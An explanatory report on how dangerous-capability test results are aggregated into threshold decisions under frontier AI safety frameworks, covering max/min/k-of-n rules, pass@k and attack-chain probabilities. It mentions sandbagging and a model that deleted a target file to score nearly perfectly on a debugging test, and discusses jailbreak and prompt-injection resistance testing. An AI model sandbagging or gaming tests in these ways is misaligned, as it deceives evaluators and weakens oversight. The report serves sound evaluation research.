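# Choosing between minimum, maximum or quantile performance when setting dangerous capability thresholds

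## How test results become a capability threshold decision

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. Developers run them on new models before release, and some also during training, in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. The tests produce many results. For example, a model may solve one hacking problem in nine out of ten attempts and another in one out of ten. From these results, the developer must decide whether the model has crossed a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. That decision depends partly on the *aggregation rule*, the procedure that turns several results into one score or verdict. The same results can put a model over the threshold if the highest one counts and under it if the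 lowest one does.

Capability thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies describe how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their most advanced ("frontier") models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI testing organisation METR, lists twelve such frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and NVIDIA. Companies began writing them voluntarily, but they now have some legal weight. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that asks for a framework.

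### What a threshold triggers, and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too, and must halt further development until it has specified what would meet the Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation,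 and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI went through this process in the summer of 2026 with Astra, a model then in development. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities based on its own evaluations and expert assessments, which was enough to trigger stronger measures. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new monitoring for all use of Astra with tools and the company's strictest security requirements for any work involving the model. Some training and testing continued under those requirements, while a significant number of workloads stayed paused. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first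 model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI therefore used two standards of proof for one threshold, "cannot rule out" and "meets", and began adding safeguards under the weaker one.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which is behind these decisions, now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the latest seems to be version 2, from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document to show how its practices match new laws, and it still described the framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

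Anthropic has revised its framework more often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It contains four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed a good deal. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic does promise delays in some situations, for example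 if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Anthropic gives its verdicts mainly in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision and pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The report is closer to a written argument than a list of scores. For example, the part on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August consists of eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

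Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, 2026, added another set, called Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. When announcing the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) described a process that starts with early-warning evaluations and leads to a "holistic" assessment, which ends in an explicit determination of whether the risk is acceptable. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged version 3.1 an improvement overall but found its new governance section thin, with the company still relying on internal judgment and limited outside accountability.

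So people at all three companies make the decision, without a binding formula. An aggregation rule still matters, because anyone who forms one opinion from forty scores is combining them somehow.

### From attempts to a verdict

Test results are combined at three layers. A *task* is one problem, and an *attempt* is one run of the model on it. First, the evaluator turns repeated attempts into a result for the task. Second, the results of many tasks become the score of an *evaluation*, a set of tasks such as a collection of hacking challenges. Third, the scores of several evaluations become a verdict on the capability threshold. The evaluations that bear on one threshold form a *suite*.

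Capability thresholds concern what could happen in the world. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. No test score measures that directly, so an evaluator needs an *indicative threshold*, or "mark", for each evaluation. A mark is a score that counts as a sign, but not proof, that the model has reached the capability threshold.

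Suppose an evaluation has four tasks, the model's success rates on them are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the mark is 0.5. There are at least five reasonable ways to decide whether the model is above the mark:

| Rule | What it compares with the mark | Value | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | the highest result | 0.9 | yes |
| Second-highest | the second result from the top | 0.6 | yes |
| Mean | the sum of the results divided by their number | 0.475 | no |
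| Median | the middle of the ordered results | 0.45 | no |
| Minimum | the lowest result | 0.1 | no |

Most of these are *k-of-n rules*, which count the threshold as crossed if at least *k* of the *n* results are above the mark, *m*. If the results are ordered from highest to lowest, *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ ≥ … ≥ *x*ₙ, this is the same as requiring *x*ₖ > *m*. The *any-of-n rule* (*k* = 1) uses the maximum, and the *all-of-n rule* (*k* = *n*) uses the minimum. Values of *k* in between use quantiles, which are points below which a given share of the results lies. The median is the quantile at one half, and with an even number of results it is usually the midpoint of the middle two, here 0.6 and 0.3.

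The convention used to calculate a percentile matters too much when there are few results. The 75th percentile of the four success rates is 0.6 by one standard method and 0.675 by another. An evaluator can avoid this problem by writing the rule as "at least two of the four".

Under an *averaging rule*, strong results offset weak ones, and the size of each result counts as well as whether it is above the mark. This makes the verdict sensitive to which tasks are in the set. Adding a fifth, easy task that the model always solves raises the mean from 0.475 to 0.58, which puts the model above the mark even though its capabilities have not changed. The median also crosses the mark, rising to 0.6, while the minimum stays at 0.1. A new task can never lower the maximum or raise the minimum, so as a test set grows, an any-of-n rule can only become easier to trigger and an all-of-n rule harder.

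A different rule can apply at each layer, and the choice at the bottom layer can determine the result at every layer above it. Suppose the success rates in the example come from ten attempts at each task, with nine, six, three and one successes. Each rate is then a mean over attempts. If the evaluator instead counts a task as solved when any one attempt succeeds, all four tasks score 1, and even the minimum across tasks is far above the mark. If all ten attempts must succeed, all four tasks score 0, and even the maximum is below the mark. Outsiders therefore learn little from a developer's report that it used "the minimum" unless they also know what the minimum was taken over.

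### Two meanings of "worst case"

Safety engineers often advise planning for the worst case. The worst case is the highest score when testing a model for dangerous capabilities, but the lowest score when testing how well a safeguard holds.

OpenAI applies the first sense to *sandbagging*, when a model performs worse on a test than it would in real conditions. If testers cannot overcome the sandbagging, the framework allows them to assume more ability than the test showed, using a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored. The second sense applies to the filters and refusals meant to stop misuse. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in plain English, 97% in other languages and 60% when the user hides the request in computer code, the average is about 85%, but 60% is the figure to plan around because an attacker can choose to use code.

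Confusing the two senses of "worst case" leads to the wrong rule. An evaluator who hears "use worst-case performance" and takes the model's lowest score on a set of hacking tasks has picked the score that makes the model look least dangerous. The two possible errors are a *miss*, judging a dangerous model to be below the threshold, and a *false alarm*, judging a harmless one to be above it. If the tests and marks stay the same, moving from the minimum toward the maximum reduces misses and increases false alarms.

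The maximum can be the wrong rule when an attack needs several different skills. If the model lacks one of them, its best skill may be a poor measure of the danger. To allow for uncertainty about what the model can do, a cautious evaluator can take the highest plausible estimate for each skill. Because the attack needs every skill, the evaluator can then base the decision on the lowest of these estimates.

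### How much the frameworks leave open

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, the same company would have reached 39%, its lowest score across the four parts of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

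Their standard for a good threshold pairs a *key risk indicator*, a measurable proxy for the level of risk such as an evaluation score, with a *key control indicator*, a measurable proxy for how well the protections work. If the first reaches a stated value, the second must reach its own stated value. The company should also be able to show, from a model of how the harm would come about, that the pair keeps the remaining risk below a maximum it has set in advance. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining that maximum. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

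This evidence about aggregation rules is indirect but fairly strong, because a company that has not said what it will measure cannot have said how it will combine the measurements. But the assessment covers only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and its scores reflect whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. It also predates the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind versions, so the ranking may have changed.

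There is no sign in the newer texts that the gap has closed. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The definitions of the thresholds are often more exact. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if either of two conditions holds, one of which has two parts that must both be true. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology joins two abilities with an "or". But the texts usually lack a similar rule for combining test results. Explicit rules do exist for single threats, including one that counts the biological evaluations on which a model beats an expert baseline.

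Anthropic's first policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. It explained that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be stricter than the threshold warrants, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons not to fix the tests in advance, but they give less support for leaving open the rule that turns scores into a decision. A developer could promise to treat the threshold as crossed when a model scores above the mark set for any one evaluation, or any three, and still replace evaluations as better ones arrive. It would need to revisit the promise as the suite grew, since each added test gives an any-of-n rule another chance to trigger, but the promise would still prevent it from choosing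 the rule after seeing the scores.

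## Working out what the threat requires of the model

The best reasons for choosing an aggregation rule come from what the threat requires of the model. An any-of-n rule raises a false alarm if the attack also needs a skill that the model lacks. An all-of-n rule misses the danger if the attacker can choose among four methods and the model is good at only one of them.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a guide by staff of the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), recommends working out what the threat requires of the model before designing a test. The evaluator starts from the decision that the results will inform, describes who might attack what, and identifies the abilities that would make a critical difference to that attacker. The evaluator only then sets the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. Gekker and colleagues want experts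 to argue about that level at the design stage, because disputes do more damage once the results are in.

### Requirement sets

An attacker can usually carry out a threat in more than one way, and each way needs its own combination of abilities. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* treats each combination as a separate set of minimum requirements, or *requirement set*. A model poses the risk if it meets every requirement in at least one set. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks entirely on its own. A model that can only write spear-phishing messages (deceptive messages tailored to one recipient) is irrelevant to this threat. The risk rises sharply if the model also has basic skill in exploiting software flaws and in *lateral movement* (getting from one machine to others in the same network).

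Within one requirement set, the weakest ability decides. Between sets, the best one decides. If *c*ₛ is the model's measured ability at step *s* and *m*ₛ is the mark for that step, the model can carry out the threat when

max over routes *r* of [ min over steps *s* in *r* of (*c*ₛ − *m*ₛ) ] > 0

For example, suppose an attacker can enter a company's network by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw, and must then move through the network and destroy data. The model scores 0.8 on phishing, 0.4 on exploitation, 0.5 on lateral movement and 0.7 on destroying data, and the mark is 0.45 for each. The weakest step is lateral movement (0.5) on the phishing route and exploitation (0.4) on the other, so the better route scores 0.5, which is above the mark. The minimum of all four scores would have put the model below the mark, even though an attacker who phishes doesn't need to exploit a flaw. The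 maximum, 0.8, would have overstated the danger, since phishing achieves little if the attacker can't then move beyond the first machine.

The calculation also shows that lateral movement is the ability to watch. If the model's lateral movement improves to 0.7, the result rises to 0.7, whereas improving its phishing to 1.0 would not change the result.

The rules in the previous section are special cases of this formula. An all-of-n rule fits a threat with a single requirement set containing all *n* abilities, and an any-of-n rule fits a threat with *n* sets of one ability each. A k-of-n rule treats every combination of *k* abilities as a working route, which is rarely true. In the example, "two of four" would count six pairs as working routes, including phishing plus exploitation, which gives the attacker two ways into the network but no ability to act once inside. A k-of-n rule can still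 make sense, but usually for a different reason, such as uncertainty about the tests.

The method's weak point is that the evaluator has to list the routes. Gekker and colleagues concede that a complete list is often unattainable and suggest refining it as testing goes on. Leaving out a route can only make the maximum over routes too low, and including a step that the model could have skipped can only make the minimum over steps too low. Models do sometimes skip steps. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging test that scored an AI system on producing output identical to a certain file. The system deleted the file, output nothing and got a nearly perfect score. An evaluator should therefore include a step only if there is a good argument that every attacker would need it.

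### Chains and alternatives as probabilities

When the scores are success rates, an evaluator can estimate how likely the whole attack is to succeed. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use two standard formulas for this. For a chain in which every step must succeed,

P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. For alternatives where one success is enough,

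P(success) = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₙ)

where each *q* is the probability that one alternative works. Anterola and colleagues apply the second formula to getting into a network, by phishing or by exploiting a flaw. It assumes that the attacker tries every alternative and that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail.

With the scores from the example, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88, and the chance of completing the attack is 0.88 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.31. The formula for alternatives applies here only to getting in. An evaluator who instead applies it to the two complete routes (0.28 by phishing and 0.14 by exploitation) gets 0.38, which is too high because both routes depend on the same lateral movement, and a failure there ends both.

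The chain formula is exact if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. But evaluators often test each step separately, starting the model from a position where the earlier steps have already worked. If they multiply those results, they assume that this starting position is as good as the one the model would have reached by itself. They also ignore any tendency for the steps to succeed or fail together, for example because some networks are easier at every stage.

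The minimum is simpler than the product and needs no assumption about how the steps interact. It is an upper limit on the chain's success rate, because a chain cannot succeed more often than its least successful step. It approximates the product fairly well when one step is much harder than the rest. With rates of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3, the product is 0.26 and the minimum is 0.3. The minimum can be a better estimate than the product of separately measured rates when successes are strongly correlated, so that a model that manages the hardest step nearly always manages the others. The two are equal if the model simply has or lacks each ability, with no partial success rates.

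The minimum success rate across steps is a poor proxy for a model's chance of completing a long chain of fairly reliable steps. A model that succeeds at each of 32 independent steps 95% of the time completes the chain only 19% of the time. The minimum can also rank models wrongly. A model with success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 on four independent steps has a lower minimum than a model with a rate of 0.6 on each, but it has a higher chance of completing all four (0.36 against 0.13).

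A test of the whole attack, where one exists, avoids these problems. Anterola and colleagues used estimated step probabilities for a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies, which multiplied to 0.084. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The two figures describe different attacks, so the gap between them does not measure the error from multiplication alone. But it suggests that multiplying plausible-looking estimates can give a result far from what a model achieves in practice.

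The average number of steps completed does not solve the problem either, because it does not measure how often a model finishes the attack. On the same network, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished in only 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation, and ten attempts are too few to be sure that the models differ. Even so, a model that always stopped at step 22 would never take over the network, yet it would have the same average as one that finished six times in ten and stopped at step 7 the other four times.

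### What the attacker can already do

In most misuse, a person performs some of the steps, but so far we have assumed that the model performs all of them. The table compares two hypothetical models on a four-step attack, assuming the steps are independent.

| | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates by step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
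| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.13 | B |
| Product if a skilled person supplies the fourth step | 0.73 | 0.22 | A |

Working alone, model B is more dangerous than model A, although its average is lower. Once a skilled person takes over the fourth step, model A is more than three times as likely to succeed as model B. If the attacker uses whichever is better at that step, the model or the person, model A becomes more dangerous once the person succeeds only about 18% of the time.

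The relevant steps are therefore those the attacker cannot already do. Gekker and colleagues consider software developers who attack the critical infrastructure where they work. These developers can already program and know the system, so a model that helps them write code or research the target adds little. They probably lack the skill to move through the network and run malicious code there, so Gekker and colleagues choose that as the ability to test. If the attacker had no inside access, the ability to research the target would also be relevant.

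Each type of attacker therefore needs a separate calculation, with a baseline for how often they would succeed without a model, because a person who can already do all four steps reliably gains nothing from either model. For example, someone who succeeds at the fourth step 90% of the time and at each of the others 20% of the time would complete the attack alone in fewer than 1% of attempts. Using model A for the first three steps raises this to 66%, and using model B raises it to 19%. The figures would be different for a threshold about help to novices, who may not be able to do any of the steps themselves.

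*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks by attackers of different skill and estimates the risk with and without AI. AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, but did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more. These results therefore don't justify testing for one type of attacker and ignoring the rest. Of 14 categories of attacker activity, AI seemed to help most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

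These numbers are estimates. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, while language models stood in for experts on the other eight, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, the estimates don't support testing against a single imagined attacker. Anterola and colleagues' chain formula has a related limitation, since it uses the same step probabilities for attackers of every skill level.

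### The same question in exams

Examiners, who faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, call an all-of-n rule *conjunctive*, an any-of-n rule *disjunctive* or *complementary*, and an averaging rule *compensatory*. The rule for getting a driving licence is conjunctive because, as *Aggregation as Unsupervised Learning and its Evaluation* (2021) points out, a brilliant result on the theory test does not make up for failing the driving test.

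The choice of rule can matter more than any reasonable change to the tests. In a surgical exam described in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainees performed eight operations, such as removing an appendix. Nine passed on their overall score, and nine passed when they also had to pass at least half of the operations. Only one trainee passed all eight.

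Research on selecting pupils for gifted programs examines these rules in more detail. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman, 2014) compared "and", "or" and "mean" rules. According to the summary in *The Limits of Multiple Measures to Increase Equity in Gifted Programs* (Long, Peters and colleagues, 2024), the "or" rule selected far more pupils than the "and" rule, and those pupils had more uneven strengths. *Designing Gifted Identification with Purpose*, by the test publisher MHS, gives figures for about 7,300 pupils in two US school districts who took three ability tests, with the threshold at the 95th percentile. Requiring a high score on any one test (the "or" rule) selected up to 9% of pupils, requiring two of three selected up to 3%, and requiring all three (the "and" rule) selected 1% or fewer.

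Averaging the three scores selected only about 1% of pupils, even though an average lets strong scores make up for weak ones. Few pupils are exceptional on all three tests, so averages cluster closer to the middle than single scores do, and fewer of them reach a mark meant for a single test. An AI developer that switches from single scores to an average but keeps the old mark could likewise make its threshold much harder to cross without intending to.

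Long and colleagues tried 16 combining rules on about 41,000 pupils in seven districts, with different cutoffs and comparison groups. No version selected pupils of color or pupils from low-income families in proportion to their numbers. These groups had lower average scores on the ability tests, the achievement tests and the teachers' ratings, so no rule for combining the three could remove the gap. Similarly, if all the evaluations of an AI model suffer from weak *elicitation* (the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort that bring out a model's full ability), every score will be too low, including the highest.

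Conjunctive rules also give measurement error more chances to change the result. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam was fairly reliable. Using a statistical model of the students' true knowledge, Möltner and colleagues estimated that 3.5% of qualified students would fail at least one exam through bad luck, while 17% of unqualified students would pass all three. Students could retake each exam twice. If they learned nothing between attempts, only 0.2% of qualified students would still fail after the retakes, but 53% of unqualified students would pass.

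In dangerous capability testing, a qualified student who fails corresponds to a miss, and an unqualified one who passes corresponds to a false alarm. The percentages depend on the exams and on how few students were unqualified, so only the direction of the result applies to models. The comparison with retakes is limited because a student who passes by luck on the third try still lacks the knowledge, whereas an attacker may be satisfied with a model that succeeds once in three tries.

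### When an average is right

An average suits tests that are noisy measures of the same ability. Suppose a model's true score on lateral movement is 0.5, and four tests each measure it with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean of the four scores will be right on average, and its error will have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Because of noise, the minimum will average about 0.4 and the maximum about 0.6. Möltner and colleagues cite the same advantage for averaging in exams, where a longer set of questions tends to be more reliable.

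An evaluator can average scores for one ability without averaging across the whole threat. For example, they can average the scores of several lateral movement tests, then include that average when taking the minimum for each route that needs lateral movement. *A clinical-holistic approach to educational assessment for learning* (Gorin, 2019) presents a grid by the education researcher Susan Brookhart that sets three kinds of combining rule against three kinds of multiple measure. Conjunctive rules naturally suit tests of different abilities that are all necessary, averages suit different tests of one ability, and disjunctive rules suit repeated chances at one test. AI evaluations contain all three kinds of measure, often in the same suite.

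Averages are also right when strength in one place makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a person can do all four steps of a job unaided, at ten days each, and uses a model to save time. A model that halves the time for any two steps and a model that cuts the time for every step by a quarter both save ten days, so the average saving contains all the relevant information.

Gekker and colleagues suggest something close to this for scoring hacking tasks. They favor all-or-nothing scores when the worry is a model acting alone, and average success on sub-tasks when the worry is a model helping a person. But the average is a fair guide to danger only if the person can do the steps the model can't. Model A's average of 0.70 is badly misleading if neither of them can handle the fourth step. The same problem arises when a model helps with research, because it may speed up most of the work but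 leave the rest as a bottleneck.

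## Combining repeated attempts at one task

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. An evaluator who runs the task many times can summarize the runs in three ways. The average success rate estimates *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the probability that all *k* succeed is *p*ᵏ. The table shows how much these three measures differ for twelve attempts.

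| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 12 succeeds (pass@12) | All 12 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 54% |

A model that usually fails may still be useful to someone who can keep trying. But if someone needs twelve successes in a row, even a model that nearly always succeeds may be a poor choice.

### Estimating pass@k

The direct way to measure pass@12 is to run twelve attempts and see whether any succeeds, but this gives only a yes or no for each task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, instead used all the results from 200 attempts at each task to estimate pass@*k* for *k* up to 100.

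Suppose that *c* of *n* attempts succeed, and the evaluator picks *k* of the *n* at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible groups, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Of these groups, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) contain only failures. The share with at least one success is the estimate:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Each group consists of *k* independent attempts, so it has a (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of containing only failures. Averaging over groups does not change that, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeats of the whole test. Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate into the formula instead, as 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ, gives results that are too low on average, even when *n* is more than five times *k*.

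An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. With 16 runs, the estimated pass@12 is 0 if none succeed, 75% (1 − 455/1,820) if one does, and 95% if two do. If the true success rate is 5%, the true pass@12 is 46%, but the evaluator will get an estimate of 0 about 44% of the time, 75% about 37% of the time, and 95% or more the rest of the time. A single lucky run can move a task's estimate from 0 to well above most marks. The usual 95% confidence interval for one success in 16 runs covers success rates from 0.2% to 30%, or a pass@12 from 2% to 99%.

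The matching estimate of the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), and it is just as fragile. One failure in 16 runs lowers the estimate for 12 successes in a row to 25%. Both scores need an *n* much larger than *k*, or at least a reported interval.

### Why the order of averaging matters

When an evaluation has several tasks, the evaluator must calculate pass@k for each task before averaging. Suppose a model never solves one task and solves another 10% of the time. Its pass@12 is 0 on the first and 72% on the second, for an average of 36%. Calculating pass@12 from its mean success rate of 5% would instead give 46%. Averaging success rates first always overstates the score, unless every task has the same success rate, because extra attempts add little or nothing on tasks that the model cannot do or already does reliably.

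For the same reason, the choice of *k* can change which of two models looks more capable. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with two sets of success rates on three problems: 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second. On a single attempt, the first set averages 53% and the second 13%. The second set moves ahead at 11 attempts, and at 20 it leads by 84% to 67%, because repeated attempts give it a fair chance on each problem, while one problem in the first set is still almost never solved.

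SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code. Astra, the OpenAI model that reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on each attempt, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them.

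Given three more attempts, Sol solved only 29% of the tasks it had failed at first, while Astra solved 93%. Most of Sol's failures were therefore on tasks it could rarely or never do, while most of Astra's were bad luck. The average success rate alone would not show this difference. However, Astra's pass@4 of 99.2% leaves almost no room for a stronger model to score higher.

The gap was wider on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry a cyberattack through many stages. Irregular, the company that ran the test, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra had an average success rate of 59% but solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. Sol averaged 27% and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), solved 6 of the 10. If the threshold were 75%, Astra would exceed it on the share of scenarios solved at least once (90%) but not on average success rate. Neither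 company gives the number of attempts per scenario, which makes "at least once" hard to interpret, since solving nine scenarios within three attempts each would be more alarming than solving nine within fifty.

### When the best attempt counts

Pass@k is the right score when failed attempts use few resources, go unnoticed and are easy to tell from successes. These conditions hold for an attacker who looks for a way to exploit a program on their own computer. Each failure uses only some computing time, the program's maker never learns of it, and the attacker can tell whether an exploit works by running it.

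Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an "oracle" that already knows which attempt is correct. Their best version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts and automatic tests to identify a working program, it solved 77.5%. Most of that gain disappeared when they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, which solved only 44.5%.

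Pass@k means little on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among five options gives a pass@12 of 93%, but a novice following laboratory advice cannot tell which of twelve contradictory answers is right. The novice could still take the most common answer. In 2025, OpenAI used a rule of this kind, consensus@32, for multiple-choice questions about biological risk.

Reliability matters more when a single failure exposes or ends the operation. If the attacker needs to act only once, the average success rate *p* is the right measure, but *p*¹² is a better guide if they must break into twelve machines in a row without raising an alarm.

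Many operations fall between these cases. Suppose that defenders catch the attacker after a failed attempt with probability *d*, and that the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The chance of succeeding before they are caught is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If an attacker keeps retrying with a model that has a 5% success rate, the chance of succeeding before defenders notice a failure is 84% if they notice one failure in a hundred, 34% if they notice one in ten, and 10% if they notice half. So even modest detection removes much of the danger of an unreliable model, but only in the stages that defenders can see. An attacker may be able to rehearse in private and act in public only once. In that case, the evaluator should use pass@k for developing the attack and the average success rate for carrying it out.

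### Matching k to the attacker's budget

*k* should be the number of attempts the feared actor could make. At launch, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra (a token is a word or part of one). An attempt that uses two million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $70. A criminal group with $7,000 could make 100 such attempts, and a government with $700,000 could make 10,000. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the criminals have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and the government is almost certain to get one. Time can limit the number of attempts more than money does, for example if the target will soon be repaired and the attempts cannot run in parallel.

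A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 45 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. Evaluators can also report the expected cost of one success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate *p*, or $1,400 in this case. This avoids fixing *k* in advance and captures improvements in efficiency. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per successful solution was about a third of Sol's, assuming the same price per token, as OpenAI reports.

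Developers have chosen quite different numbers of attempts. In 2025 tests compared by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, Anthropic reported pass@30 on hacking challenges and OpenAI reported pass@12. Anthropic used pass@5 for some long virology questions, and OpenAI often used pass@1 for AI self-improvement. A model with a 5% chance of solving each hacking challenge on any one attempt would score 79% under Anthropic's rule and 46% under OpenAI's. OpenAI's rules for attempts now also differ between the cyber benchmarks it used for Astra.

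Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, warn against making *k* too large. With enough attempts, flawed reasoning can reach the right answer by chance, and differences between models become hard to distinguish from noise. They recommend values between 2 and 32. This is good advice for testing mathematical reasoning, their subject, but it is weaker for hacking, because an exploit found by luck still works.

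The test settings should also suit the chosen *k*. One such setting is *temperature*, which controls how varied a language model's outputs are. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. An evaluator who uses the best temperature for single attempts may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker could do. Assuming that attempts are independent can also cause an underestimate, since a real attacker learns from failed attempts and changes approach.

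### When the model must survive every attack

The roles are reversed in tests of safeguards. In one test of *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI let automated attackers adapt over several turns of conversation. For a budget of *n* attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This is equivalent to applying the any-of-n rule to the attacker, because the defender's score is 1 minus the attacker's pass@n.

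The same system card reports average success per query against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. At those rates, Astra would resist all of 100 independent attempts 81% of the time, and Sol 2%. For 1,000 attempts, Astra's figure would be 12%. A near-perfect average may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model withstands an attacker who can automate the attempts.

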